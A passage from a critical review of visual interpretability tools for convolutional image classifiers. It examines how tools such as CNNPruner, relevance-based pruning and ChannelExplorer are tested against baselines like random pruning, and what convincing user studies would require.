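The third case does use the pictures. The researchers pruned a network that sorts photographs of scenery into six classes, and noticed that one late round of pruning had badly hurt "buildings". Overall accuracy had fallen by just 0.3 percentage points, but more than a tenth of the 3,000 test answers had changed between right and wrong. The network now misclassified 168 photographs it used to get right, and correctly classified 159 it used to get wrong. "Mountain" had gained 11.62 points, while "buildings" had lost about 7.

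They looked at the filter pictures for photographs of buildings that the network now got wrong. The plan had removed Filters 0 and 5, which had low sensitivity and high instability. On these photographs, however, Filters 1 and 6 gave the noisiest pictures. The researchers removed those two instead, and ran each plan ten times to allow for randomness in the fine-tuning:

| Average over ten runs | Original plan | Revised plan |
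|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all classes | 85.18% | 85.30% |
| Accuracy, "buildings" | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| All classes: newly wrong / newly right | 158.3 / 149.7 | 157.0 / 152.1 |
| "Buildings": newly wrong / newly right | 35.1 / 12.1 | 20.2 / 17.8 |

The repeated runs make this much better evidence than a single result, which could be due to luck. The revised plan clearly helped "buildings" but did little for the network as a whole. Under the original plan, the network lost a net 23.0 correctly classified photographs of buildings, compared with 2.4 under the revised plan, a difference of about 21. Over all six classes the difference was only about 4, so the other five classes together must have done worse by about 17 photographs under the revised plan. "Mountain" probably did worse, because the researchers had credited part of its gain to removing Filter 5, which the revised plan keeps. They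 don't report its accuracy under the revised plan.

Such a trade can be worth making because, as the researchers point out, a self-driving car needs to recognise pedestrians more than distant mountains. But the experiment can't show that the pictures were necessary. The problem was already visible in the accuracy figures for each class, and the pictures only helped to choose two filters out of eight. Recomputing sensitivity on photographs of buildings alone would have ranked the same eight filters for that class. With only 28 possible pairs, the researchers could also have tried them all. They measured the improvement on the same test photographs in which they had found the problem, which favours the revised plan.

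Another difficulty is that guided backpropagation can show what a filter responds to, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response. The visualization is computed from the filter back to the image, so the layers after the filter don't affect it.

Two pruning experts who tried the tool were enthusiastic about it, including its pictures. After a half-hour introduction, they took about an hour to get used to the tool and went through the same three cases. The researchers didn't ask them to prune one network with the pictures and another without. Scale would also be a problem, because VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, and looking at each for ten seconds, for a single photograph, would take almost 12 hours.

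### Filters that look important

Someone choosing by eye will probably want to keep a filter that responds to one recognisable thing and delete one that responds to a bit of everything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this intuition. They measured how selective each unit was for its favourite class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

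Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for that class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit can be a whole channel of a CNN. If a channel averages 6 on wolves and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is 0.5. A channel active only on wolves would score 1.

Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so switching off more selective channels tended to increase the loss less. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were also no more important than others.

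This is a good reason not to keep a filter just because its picture is clear, but it isn't a reason to delete selective filters. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for classes, and say they don't know whether the result extends to features such as fur or wheels. They also measured the loss over all classes together. Suppose an ImageNet network recognises 80% of timber wolves and deleting one filter reduces this to zero. With 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points, so the filter would look unimportant by that measure.

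Switching off one unit at a time can also hide redundancy. If two filters do the same job, removing either one may not affect the network's performance, but removing both severely damages it. A pruning program that scores every filter once and then deletes a large batch can easily remove both.

### Relevance in one small layer

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, replaced the person with a number. They rank filters by layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that CRP extends. Their version divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions only:

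Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ ] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j in the next layer, and the superscript ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The sum over k runs over all units that feed into j.

A made-up example shows the steps. Units A, B and C feed into P and Q, and the class score is 3P + 2Q:

| Unit | Activation | Contribution to P | Contribution to Q | Relevance |
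|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 2 for P and 2 for Q, so the class score is 6 + 4 = 10. Yeom and colleagues start every image with a relevance of 1 at the correct class, however confident the network is, so that every image counts equally. P supplied 6 of the 10 points and Q supplied 4, so their relevances are 0.6 and 0.4. P's positive contributions came equally from A and B, so each receives 0.3. Q's came from B and C in a ratio of 3 to 1, so B receives another 0.3 and C receives 0.1. The relevances of A, B and C are therefore 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which still add up to 1. C has the largest activation but the least relevance, so the program would delete it first.

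Deleting B would reduce the class score from 10 to 0, so B is rightly ranked first. The order of A and C is more debatable. Without A the score falls to 8, but without C it rises to 14, because C had been suppressing P. The rise does no harm for this image, but on an image of another class, suppressing P may prevent a wrong answer. Relevance traced from the correct class does not include that benefit in C's score. The filters for round buttons that counted against "laptop" played this role.

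For a convolutional filter, the program adds up the relevance at all positions of its channel and over a set of reference images. The pruning loop then has four steps:

1. Compute the relevance of every filter on the reference images.
2. Delete the 5% of filters with the least relevance, counted across the whole network.
3. Fine-tune the network, if there are enough data and computing power.
4. Recompute the relevances and repeat until the network is small enough or accuracy drops too far.

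### Results after fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues compared relevance with three other criteria: the size of a filter's weights, the gradient of the loss, and the Taylor criterion. They started with networks trained on ImageNet, adapted them to smaller datasets, and fine-tuned after each round of pruning. A selection of their results, as test accuracy in percent:

| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weights | Gradient | Taylor | Relevance |
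|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.59 | 82.07 | 82.72 | 83.00 | 83.99 |
| VGG-16, 102 kinds of flower | 70% | 82.26 | 71.84 | 70.53 | 72.11 | 74.59 |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.36 | 97.90 | 97.19 | 97.54 | 98.24 |
| ResNet-50, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.28 | 80.17 | 78.71 | 80.26 | 85.38 |
| ResNet-50, 8 kinds of sport | 55% | 96.17 | 88.27 | 86.38 | 87.55 | 94.22 |

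Pruning by relevance gives the highest accuracy in every row, by a small margin on VGG-16 and a larger one on ResNet-50. But networks that have lost equal numbers of filters can differ in speed. On the scenes, the VGG-16 pruned by relevance still needed 6.94 billion multiplications per image, compared with 4.66 billion for the one pruned by the Taylor criterion, which had removed more filters from the early layers. Removing fewer filters with the Taylor criterion might therefore match relevance pruning in both accuracy and speed. Comparing the accuracy of networks that need the same number of multiplications would show whether it does.

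The most important missing baseline is random pruning. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, deleted the same share of filters from every layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, choosing them either by a published criterion or at random. They fine-tuned the network after pruning each layer, then once more at the end with a tenth of the training data. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 69%.

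| Criterion | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Size of the weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Share of zeros in the output | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Gradient of the loss | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Pruning filters at random beat pruning by gradient at every level and roughly tied with two other criteria. Only pruning by the size of the weights did consistently better. When the researchers fine-tuned on all the training data, its lead shrank to 67.6% against 67.0% with half the filters gone. On ResNet-50, random pruning was slightly ahead. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the network recovers because of its plasticity, its ability to relearn with the remaining filters, and not because of the criterion used to choose them. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks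 using Random Pruning* (2018) makes the same argument.

They also tried a class-specific score, like the baseline suggested above for "buildings". They computed it from the gradient on images from 52 ImageNet classes, and the network then had to recognise only those classes. With half the filters removed, it reached 79.5%, compared with 82.0% for random pruning. So a class-specific score may not beat random pruning, at least when the network is then fine-tuned on the same classes.

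These results weaken the case for pruning by relevance with fine-tuning, but don't refute it. Outperforming the gradient criterion is weak evidence for relevance if random deletion can do the same. The lead over weight size is stronger evidence, because pruning by weight size did better than random deletion on VGG-16. However, we can't combine these two results to conclude that relevance would beat random deletion, because Yeom and colleagues let the number of filters removed from each layer vary with the criterion, whereas Mittal and colleagues fixed the share. None of these experiments compared relevance with random deletion under the same rules.

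### When nobody can retrain the network

Plasticity helps only if the network can be fine-tuned after pruning. A hospital might have only a few dozen labelled scans, too few to retrain on without overfitting, or a phone might lack the computing power. The evidence for pruning by relevance score is strongest in cases like these.

Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, computed the scores from ten images of each, and pruned without changing the remaining weights. They repeated this 20 times with different classes. At the pruning levels where each gap was widest, relevance beat the Taylor criterion by 61.8 percentage points on ResNet-18, 51.8 on ResNet-50 and 9.6 on VGG-16, and it beat weight size by 48.3, 30.2 and 27.1 points. All of these leads except the 9.6 are far larger than those in the table of fine-tuned results, where the largest is 7.8 points.

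In a second test, Yeom and colleagues used ten photographs of cats and ten of dogs to prune ImageNet networks down to telling cats from dogs. When they pruned filters by relevance, accuracy stayed close to 100% as pruning went on, except in 2 of 20 runs with VGG-16. In those runs, accuracy dropped when about half the filters had been pruned, then recovered. They investigated the drop but could not explain it.

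Their experiments with toy networks help explain why the choice of filters matters more here. They trained networks with 3,000 hidden units to classify points on a plane, then deleted 1,000 units without fine-tuning. On the four-class problem, the unpruned network classified 95.0% of the training points correctly. With five reference points per class, pruning by relevance lowered this to 91.9%, by weight size to 91.0%, by the Taylor criterion to 77.3% and by gradient to 68.0%.

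Low relevance evidently doesn't identify the only set of units that a network can do without, though. On the three toy problems, the 250 units with the lowest relevance overlapped by 0.2% to 9.8% with the 250 that had the smallest weights, while two random sets of that size would share about 8%. With only one reference point per class, pruning by relevance did much worse than pruning by weight size, at 63.0% against 91.0%, because relevance, unlike weight size, depends on the examples.

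These tests also omit random deletion. Mittal and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, random deletion did no more damage than the other criteria except in the first four layers, where pruning by weight size did less. But they fine-tuned the network after pruning each layer, so the damage never accumulated. Without fine-tuning, random deletion would probably do badly, as pruning by weight size does, and checking this would take very little computation. Mean activation on the same ten images would be another useful baseline, because it also adapts to the task but needs no explanation method.

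### Ranking whole layers of object detectors

The advantage doesn't extend to every score with a similar motivation. Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, multiplied each activation by the gradient of the loss, took absolute values and added them up over a layer. This is closer to the Taylor criterion than to relevance propagation. They set the weights of the lowest-scoring 5% of layers to zero, without fine-tuning, and compared the result with ranking layers by the total size of their weights. The table shows the relative change in mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a detector finds and names objects:

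| Detector | Ranked by weights | Ranked by gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| ResNet-50 | −1.3% | −3.3% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | +2.0% | −2.6% |
| RetinaNet | −1.3% | 0.0% |

The abstract claims a better balance of accuracy and speed and cites RetinaNet, but pruning with the new score lost more accuracy on the other four networks. Most of the differences are tiny, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

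The reported speeds are harder to believe. MobileNetV2 ran more than twice as fast after either kind of pruning, but the program had only written zeros into some layers, and Shukla and Tapas acknowledge that the theoretical amount of computation stayed the same. Ordinary graphics hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so the speed-up may well have come from the timing conditions. Physically removing filters is a better test. Mittal and colleagues deleted half the filters of a Faster R-CNN detector at random and fine-tuned it, which raised its speed from 7.5 to 13 images per second and lowered its mean average precision only from 0.66 to 0.648.

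### When one class starts to fail

One weakness of relevance-based pruning is that accuracy on a single class can collapse, which average accuracy partly conceals. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, pruned ImageNet networks for two randomly chosen classes, with 30 reference images of each and no fine-tuning. Once accuracy on one class began to fall, it often collapsed, until the network classified every image as the other class.

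Yasui and colleagues explain the collapse as a vicious circle. When pruning happens to hurt one class, less signal reaches its output, so the filters that serve the class receive less relevance. The program deletes them in the next round, and accuracy on the class falls further. The accuracy curves clearly show the collapse, but Yasui and colleagues infer this explanation from the way relevance flows. The details may be different, because starting every image with a relevance of 1, as Yeom and colleagues do, should keep a failing class from losing all influence on the scores.

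Their remedy is to check accuracy after each round, using the harmonic mean over the classes:

A = (number of classes) / Σ (1 / accuracy of class c)

If two classes are both at 90%, A is 90%. If one is at 100% and the other at 80%, the ordinary average is still 90%, but A is 88.9%. If either class falls to zero, so does A. The program starts by deleting 5% of the filters at a time. When A falls, it undoes the deletion and halves the amount, down to a single filter. If deleting even that filter lowers A, the program tries other low-relevance filters, up to ten in all, and removes the one whose deletion lowers A the least.

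The table gives the accuracy averaged over the whole course of pruning, from no filters removed to 95%:

| Network | Weights | Relevance, recomputed each round | Relevance with accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 42.9% | 74.9% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.9% | 75.1% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 79.6% | 87.0% |

The worse-off class benefited most, with its average accuracy on VGG-16 rising from 49.3% to 79.2% in one run and from 39.5% to 82.6% in the other. The checks take extra time only once, before anyone uses the pruned network.

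Yasui and colleagues also added the same checks to pruning by weight size, which raised average accuracy on VGG-16 from 42.9% to 81.2%. This reduced the lead of relevance over weight size from 32 points to about 5. When the network can't be retrained, the simpler score can therefore provide much of the benefit of relevance, provided that the program keeps testing the network on a few labelled images. Pruning at random with the same checks would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on using a score at all.

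Relevance with accuracy checks also gave the best results on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. But neither part of the method addresses the problem of a network that relies on a hospital's marker in medical images. The filter for that marker will have high relevance, and deleting it will lower accuracy on images that contain the marker, so the program will keep it. Yeom and colleagues suggest, as future work, using heatmaps from the same calculation to see which image features pruning affects most, and so to avoid creating Clever Hans predictors. A person would again have to inspect images and judge whether the network ought to use the features that survive.

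## ChannelExplorer: one tool tried on all three tasks

Most researchers have tested their visual explanations on one task at a time. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen of the University of Utah used one tool to look for confusable classes and mislabelled images and to guide pruning. These are roughly the uses that Szandała and Maciejewski had imagined for PRISM. The team released a preprint in May 2025 and a revised version in 2026. The tool produced plausible examples for each task, but the researchers measured the outcome only for pruning, and that experiment is better evidence about the network than about the tool.

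### One number per channel

ChannelExplorer reduces each channel's grid of activations to a single number, its summary. There are four ways to do this. Suppose a very small grid holds the values 0, 1, 3 and −4:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | √(0² + 1² + 3² + 4²) | 5.1 |
| Sum above a threshold | 3 + 4, for a threshold of 2 | 7 |
| Average | (0 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 4 | 2 |
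| Maximum | largest of 0, 1, 3 and 4 | 4 |

The default is the sum above a threshold, which Otsu's algorithm sets by splitting the values into a low and a high group that differ as much as possible. All four summaries ignore minus signs. Otherwise the values in the example would add up to zero, and the channel would look inactive.

Ignoring the signs has a drawback because the tool normally uses activations from before ReLU. The −4 counts as a strong response even though the next layer never receives it. About 19% of the channels in InceptionV3, the CNN used for most of the examples, contain negative values. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compared summaries before and after ReLU and saw no qualitative difference in the pictures, so the drawback may not matter much in practice.

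The summary also discards location, so a channel that responds to a shark's fin can have the same summary as one that responds to a corner of the photograph. To tell them apart, the user clicks on a channel to see its activations laid over the image.

### Three views of a layer

The tool represents each image as a list of summaries, one per channel. The scatterplot uses t-SNE, an algorithm that places images with similar lists close together on a plane but can distort larger distances. To compensate, the tool also clusters the full lists and outlines each cluster.

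The similarity matrix compares images by their most active channels. For each image i, the tool collects the set Sᵢ of channels with the highest summaries, which make up a share η of the layer. The Jaccard similarity of two images is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in either:

Jᵢⱼ = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

In a layer of ten channels with η = 0.4, each set has four members. If one image's set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and another's is {3, 4, 5, 6}, they share two of six channels, so J is 0.33. This is only slightly above the similarity of about 0.25 expected by chance, since two random sets of four share 1.6 channels on average. J also depends heavily on η, and every pair of images would score 1 with η = 1. The main text doesn't give the η used for the published matrices, so their values are useful mainly for comparing pairs within one matrix.

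The heatmap has a row for each channel and a column for each image, with the columns grouped by class. A channel that responds to every tiger shark and to little else shows up as a dark stripe across the tiger shark columns. The tool sorts the rows by how much the classes differ:

ζₖ = Σ d(cₖᵘ, cₖᵛ), over all pairs of classes u and v

Here cₖᵘ is the list of channel k's summaries for the images in class u, and d is the Euclidean distance between two lists. As printed, this formula can go badly wrong. Take two channels and two classes with two images each:

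| Channel | Class 1 | Class 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 5.7 |
| B | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 14.1 |

Channel B ranks higher than channel A, even though A separates the classes perfectly and B doesn't separate them at all. Swapping the two images in class 2 would reduce B's distance to zero. Comparing the class averages would avoid this problem, giving 4 for A and 0 for B. The score also grows with the size of the activations, so a channel with weak responses will rank near the bottom even if it distinguishes the classes cleanly. This matters because the tool suggests pruning the lowest-ranked channels.

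### Similar classes and hidden subtypes

To look for problematic classes, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues began with 50 ImageNet classes. The tool used the average Jaccard similarity between classes to cluster them into a hierarchy, with groups for fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects. The researchers then picked bison, ox, ibex and bighorn, and added cats for comparison. With ten images per class, bison overlapped strongly with ox, and ibex with bighorn, so the team merged the pairs into "bovid" and "caprines".

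They call this overlap "confusion", but they give no error counts for either pair, whereas Blocks started from such counts. They argue that a confusion matrix misses classes that a network gets right with low confidence or by using overlapping channels. This is a fair point, but for the overlap to count as confusion, it still has to predict something, such as errors on harder photographs.

Overlap alone doesn't show that a network confuses two classes. Another of their experiments examined a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. In its last convolutional block, coral reefs overlapped with cliffs and orangutans with Persian cats, probably because of similar textures. But the discriminator doesn't sort photographs by subject, so it can't misclassify an orangutan as a cat.

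The scatterplot is more useful here because it can show structure within a class, which a confusion matrix doesn't show. With 20 images per class, "ox" split into muskoxen and bulls, and "bison" into animals in cold and in hot surroundings. The researchers turned these into separate classes, retrained the final layer for 1,002 classes instead of 1,000, and report that accuracy and speed stayed the same. Adding the classes is a modest achievement, because the network's features already separated the subtypes and the new layer only had to learn to label them. The main text doesn't report whether the network made fewer mistakes about oxen or bison afterwards.

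The two splits also call for different responses. Muskoxen are more closely related to sheep and goats than to cattle, so those photographs may be mislabeled. The bison are presumably all bison, but a network that separates them by snow may be relying on the background. *ChannelExplorer*'s download page on PyPI lists a dozen splits, including black and white Labradors, red wolves in summer and winter, and refrigerators with the door open or closed. Most of these look like ordinary variety. Comparing the error rates of the two halves, as Barlow does with its leaves, would show which splits are problematic.

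### Tigers among the tiger cats

The outlier example uses 50 images from ImageNet's "tiger cat" class. A small group lay far from the rest in the scatterplot, and the researchers found that these images showed tigers. The separation was consistent in the last few blocks of InceptionV3, from mixed8 to mixed10.

This is a real labelling error, and the tool made it easy to see. But the researchers don't report how many of the 50 images showed tigers, how many of those were in the separate cluster, or how many cats were wrongly placed there. If the images were a random sample of the training data, Kisel and colleagues' estimate of 23.8% would imply about 12 tigers. The researchers could have labelled all 50 by hand in a few minutes and calculated the detection rate.

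It is also an easy case because a dozen tigers can form their own cluster, which a single mislabelled image usually can't. InceptionV3 had also learned "tiger" as a separate class, so it had good features for telling tigers from cats. An obvious baseline, which needs no scatterplot, would be to list the "tiger cat" images that the network classifies as tigers.

The team's 2024 poster (Zaman, Wang and Rosen) had already used the tiger cat example, and the later paper adds no second class with known errors. The tool's PyPI page advertises "automatic outlier flagging" but gives no detection rate either. An automatic version would have to distinguish tigers labelled as cats from correctly labelled images such as the winter wolves, which also form a distinct group within their class. In the published example, a person made that distinction by looking at the photographs.

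### Removing three quarters of a layer

For pruning, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues looked at the bottom of the heatmap for mixed10, InceptionV3's last convolutional block. The channels there responded sporadically to images of every class, and often to the borders or corners of the photograph. One was active in the bottom left corner whatever the image showed. The researchers removed more and more channels and tested the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, running each test five times. They also pruned VGG-16 with two standard methods, one that deletes individual small weights and one that deletes whole filters with small weights:

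| Network | Removed | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | nothing | 0.500 ± 0.003 |
| InceptionV3 | 74% of the channels in mixed10 | 0.498 ± 0.004 |
| VGG-16 | 40% of the layer weights, by either standard method | 0.501 ± 0.005 |

The pruned InceptionV3 ran 12.1% faster on a CPU. On a GPU, the speed didn't change until about 70% of the channels were removed, and then inference time improved by about 50%. The researchers mention no fine-tuning, so the network apparently kept its performance without retraining.

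This is good evidence that most of the channels in mixed10 are dispensable, at least by this measure, but not that the heatmap identified the right ones. The main text reports no test in which the researchers removed 74% of the channels at random. Random deletion might have done just as well, as it often did in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. The ranking would deserve a lot of credit if random deletion gave 0.3, but would have contributed nothing if it also gave 0.498.

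The choice of classes is another reason for doubt. The heatmap of the border channels covers only sharks, hens, dogs and two kinds of cat. If the ranking used for pruning came from the same five classes, it contained no information about others, such as chairs or lorries, yet precision over all of ImageNet barely changed. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that a channel with little value for the selected classes may be useful for others. The lack of visible damage suggests that many other sets of channels could have been pruned safely too.

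Even the order of removal is unclear. According to the paper, the researchers removed channels "in descending order of importance", which would mean the most important first. They probably meant the reverse, since they were testing the lowest-ranked channels. Pruning in both directions would have been a helpful control, because if the ranking is meaningful, removing the top 74% should do much more harm than removing the bottom 74%.

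The comparison with the standard methods is also inconclusive. It uses a different network and a different amount of pruning, and the main text gives no score for the unpruned VGG-16. The researchers describe the results as comparable to those of their manually pruned model, which shows at most that pruning with the heatmap works as well as automatic methods.

### Separating classes and being replaceable

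There is also a reason to think that the heatmap ranks channels by the wrong property. A channel for fur may separate animals from vehicles very well and still be redundant. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested this distinction on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, which they had trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They measured how closely each channel's activation followed the network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They also measured how much the channel overlapped with the others in its layer:

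overlap(i) = average over j ≠ i of −½ ln(1 − ρᵢⱼ²)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between channels i and j. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83 to the average, while a correlation of 0.1 contributes only 0.005, so a few pairs of near-duplicate channels raise the average much more than many weakly correlated pairs.

Safaai and colleagues combined overlap with a measure of how strongly a channel responds to variation in its input. When they pruned networks to the same amount of computation, these local measures predicted which channels could be removed more reliably than measures of task relevance. The local and task-related rankings were strongly correlated before training but almost unrelated afterwards. Tests on other datasets, including 100 ImageNet classes, gave broadly similar results. But the local measures are not always the best choice, since weight size remained the strongest single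 baseline on VGG-16.

ChannelExplorer's ζ differs from Safaai and colleagues' measure of relevance, but both measure how a channel relates to the classes, not whether other channels could replace it. Rows with matching patterns in the heatmap would be a better sign of redundancy than a missing stripe, but a user would have to look through 2,048 rows to find them in mixed10.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues argue instead that their tool gives people control that automatic methods don't, because someone who sees which classes a channel responds to can decide where to accept a loss of accuracy. The "buildings" example from *CNNPruner* shows that such trade-offs exist, but the main text of the ChannelExplorer paper reports only average precision, not the effect on any class a user tried to protect. The stripes may also be a poor guide, since Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective channels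 were no more important to a network's overall performance than others. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues could test their claim by asking someone to prune the network while protecting its accuracy on sharks, then comparing that accuracy with a randomly pruned network's.

### What nine students agreed on

Nine graduate students tried the tool for an hour each. All had taken a course in deep learning, but only four were working with it, and three came from fields outside computer science. They used 25 photographs, five each of white sharks, tiger sharks, African hunting dogs, Persian cats and Egyptian cats.

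Before seeing any predictions, seven of the nine students guessed from the photographs that one white shark might be confused with a tiger shark. Seven again picked it as a confusing image in the scatterplot. Using the similarity matrix, all nine agreed that the two shark classes overlapped most and that the dogs were the least confused. They split five to four over whether Persian cats or white sharks varied most within their class.

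The researchers also asked where in the network the confusion became less noticeable. The students' answers varied widely, but all came from the same four blocks: mixed6, mixed7, mixed9 and mixed10. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues treat this as stable reasoning about layers, which seems generous because those are four of the last five blocks. The students suggested that retraining those layers might improve accuracy, but the paper doesn't report anyone trying it.

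Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues measured agreement because they assumed that a black-box network has no single correct explanation. Agreement shows that people can read the displays consistently, but nine people looking at the same matrix will usually find the same dark cell whether or not it means anything. The photographs had also already led most of the participants to the sharks. Some questions had answers the researchers could have checked. For example, the class scores would have shown whether the network could easily distinguish that white shark from a tiger shark.

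In the last task, the students used the heatmap to identify channels that responded to the wrong things. They all chose channels from the bottom half, and removing all the chosen channels left the network's performance unchanged. Students picking at random from the bottom half would probably have got the same result, because the tool had already sorted the channels and the researchers' own experiment had shown that the layer could lose 74% of them without harm.

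## What a convincing test of each use would need

For each main case, the table lists the known answer the researchers had, the simpler method they compared with, what they measured, and whether the decision was made by a person or based on a score.

| Work | Claimed use | Ground truth | Baseline | Outcome measured | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakken and colleagues | predict confused classes | errors after retraining | none | informal match with the confusion matrix | person |
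| Szandała and Maciejewski | flag ambiguous classes | none | none | none | clustering, then a person |
| Alsallakh and colleagues | group confused classes, retrain | labels | network trained without the hierarchy | error rate | person |
| Singla and colleagues | find conditions with many errors | labels | error rate of the whole class | concentration of errors | decision tree; a person named the conditions |
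| Lapuschkin and colleagues | find misleading cues | a tag already found by hand | clustering the photographs | separate group for the tag; effect of editing it | clustering, then a person |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | find misleading cues | photographs with the cue but no object | network before repair | AUC | person |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | find planted faults | planted | no group without heatmaps | willingness to recommend the network | person |
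| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | find planted faults | planted | predictions only | willingness to recommend the network | person |
| Chong and colleagues | detect outliers | other datasets, altered images | three other detectors | AUROC | score |
| Dreyer and colleagues (PCX) | detect outliers | other datasets, related classes | three other detectors | AUROC | score |
| *CNNPruner* | choose filters to prune | accuracy after pruning | the original pruning plan | accuracy, overall and for one class | person |
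| Yeom and colleagues | choose filters to prune | accuracy after pruning | three other scores, not chance | accuracy | score |
| Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues | all three uses | accuracy, for pruning only | standard methods on another network | average precision, for pruning only | person, using the tool's ranking |

The researchers compared a score with three alternatives when it made the decision, but they usually had one comparison or none when a person decided. This is understandable, because running another score takes little more than computing time, while a study with people takes weeks. But the pictures matter only when a person looks at them, so they have had the weakest tests.

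### Saying in advance what would count as failure

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers state beforehand which result would support a claim and which would count against it. They show how to strengthen a vague claim about neurons in stages, and the same can be done with PRISM's colours:

1. "PRISM reveals problematic classes." No result could clearly contradict this.
2. "Some classes that the network confuses will have similar colours." This is testable, but among 1,000 classes such a pair almost certainly exists.
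3. "The network will confuse classes with similar colours more often than other classes." This could turn out to be false, but it could also be true merely because the colours follow the animals' coats.
4. "The 500 pairs with the most similar colours will account for more errors on new images than the 500 pairs with the most similar names." This names a rival explanation and the result that would favour it.

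*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also comparing results with those from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if someone tests 512 channels of a CNN for a link to some cue at a 5% significance level, about 26 will pass even if none is related to the cue. Correcting for the number of tests removes this error, but it doesn't show whether an effect well above chance is also larger than in a network with random weights.

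This comparison would take little compute for PRISM's map of five canines. One could repeat the clustering with 20 untrained copies of VGG-16 with random weights. Random filters still respond to light and dark, so the white Samoyeds might form a separate group in those maps too. If the trained network separated the classes better than all 20 copies, the p-value would be 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

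Statistical care alone doesn't make a tool useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. They rate a proposal by how precisely it describes the action and how well the researchers have tested it. Szandała and Maciejewski's remark about pruning would score low on both. The problem is widespread. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

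Orgad and colleagues also object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Bakken and colleagues, for example, placed PFV's pictures beside those of Grad-CAM and another heatmap method, but did not compare how well the three helped anyone do a task. The right comparison is with whatever a practitioner would otherwise use, such as a confusion matrix. The papers proposing these standards are position papers, so they give reasons for the standards but no evidence that tools meeting them work better in practice.

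### Hidden cues and sound networks

To test whether pictures help people validate a classifier, researchers need both sound networks and networks with faults that participants don't know about. A reasonable study might use 40 networks, half of them faulty. The cues planted to create the faults should vary, and could include a small tag, a texture, a blurred background, a change in lighting and the absence of an object. A study that planted only tags would provide little evidence about blur, which was harder to detect in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Before recruiting participants, the researchers should use a measure like the spurious score to confirm that each faulty network relies on its cue and that the sound ones don't.

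Participants should hear only that some of the networks may have problems. Each should see just a few networks, because someone who has found a hospital tag in one will look for tags in the next. They should name the suspicious feature and suggest a fix instead of giving a rating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends asking people to identify the cause of errors with and without an explanation, recording their accuracy and time, and measuring how often their proposed fixes work. It also warns that such studies are expensive and that expertise can distort them, since an explanation clear to a researcher may be opaque to a doctor.

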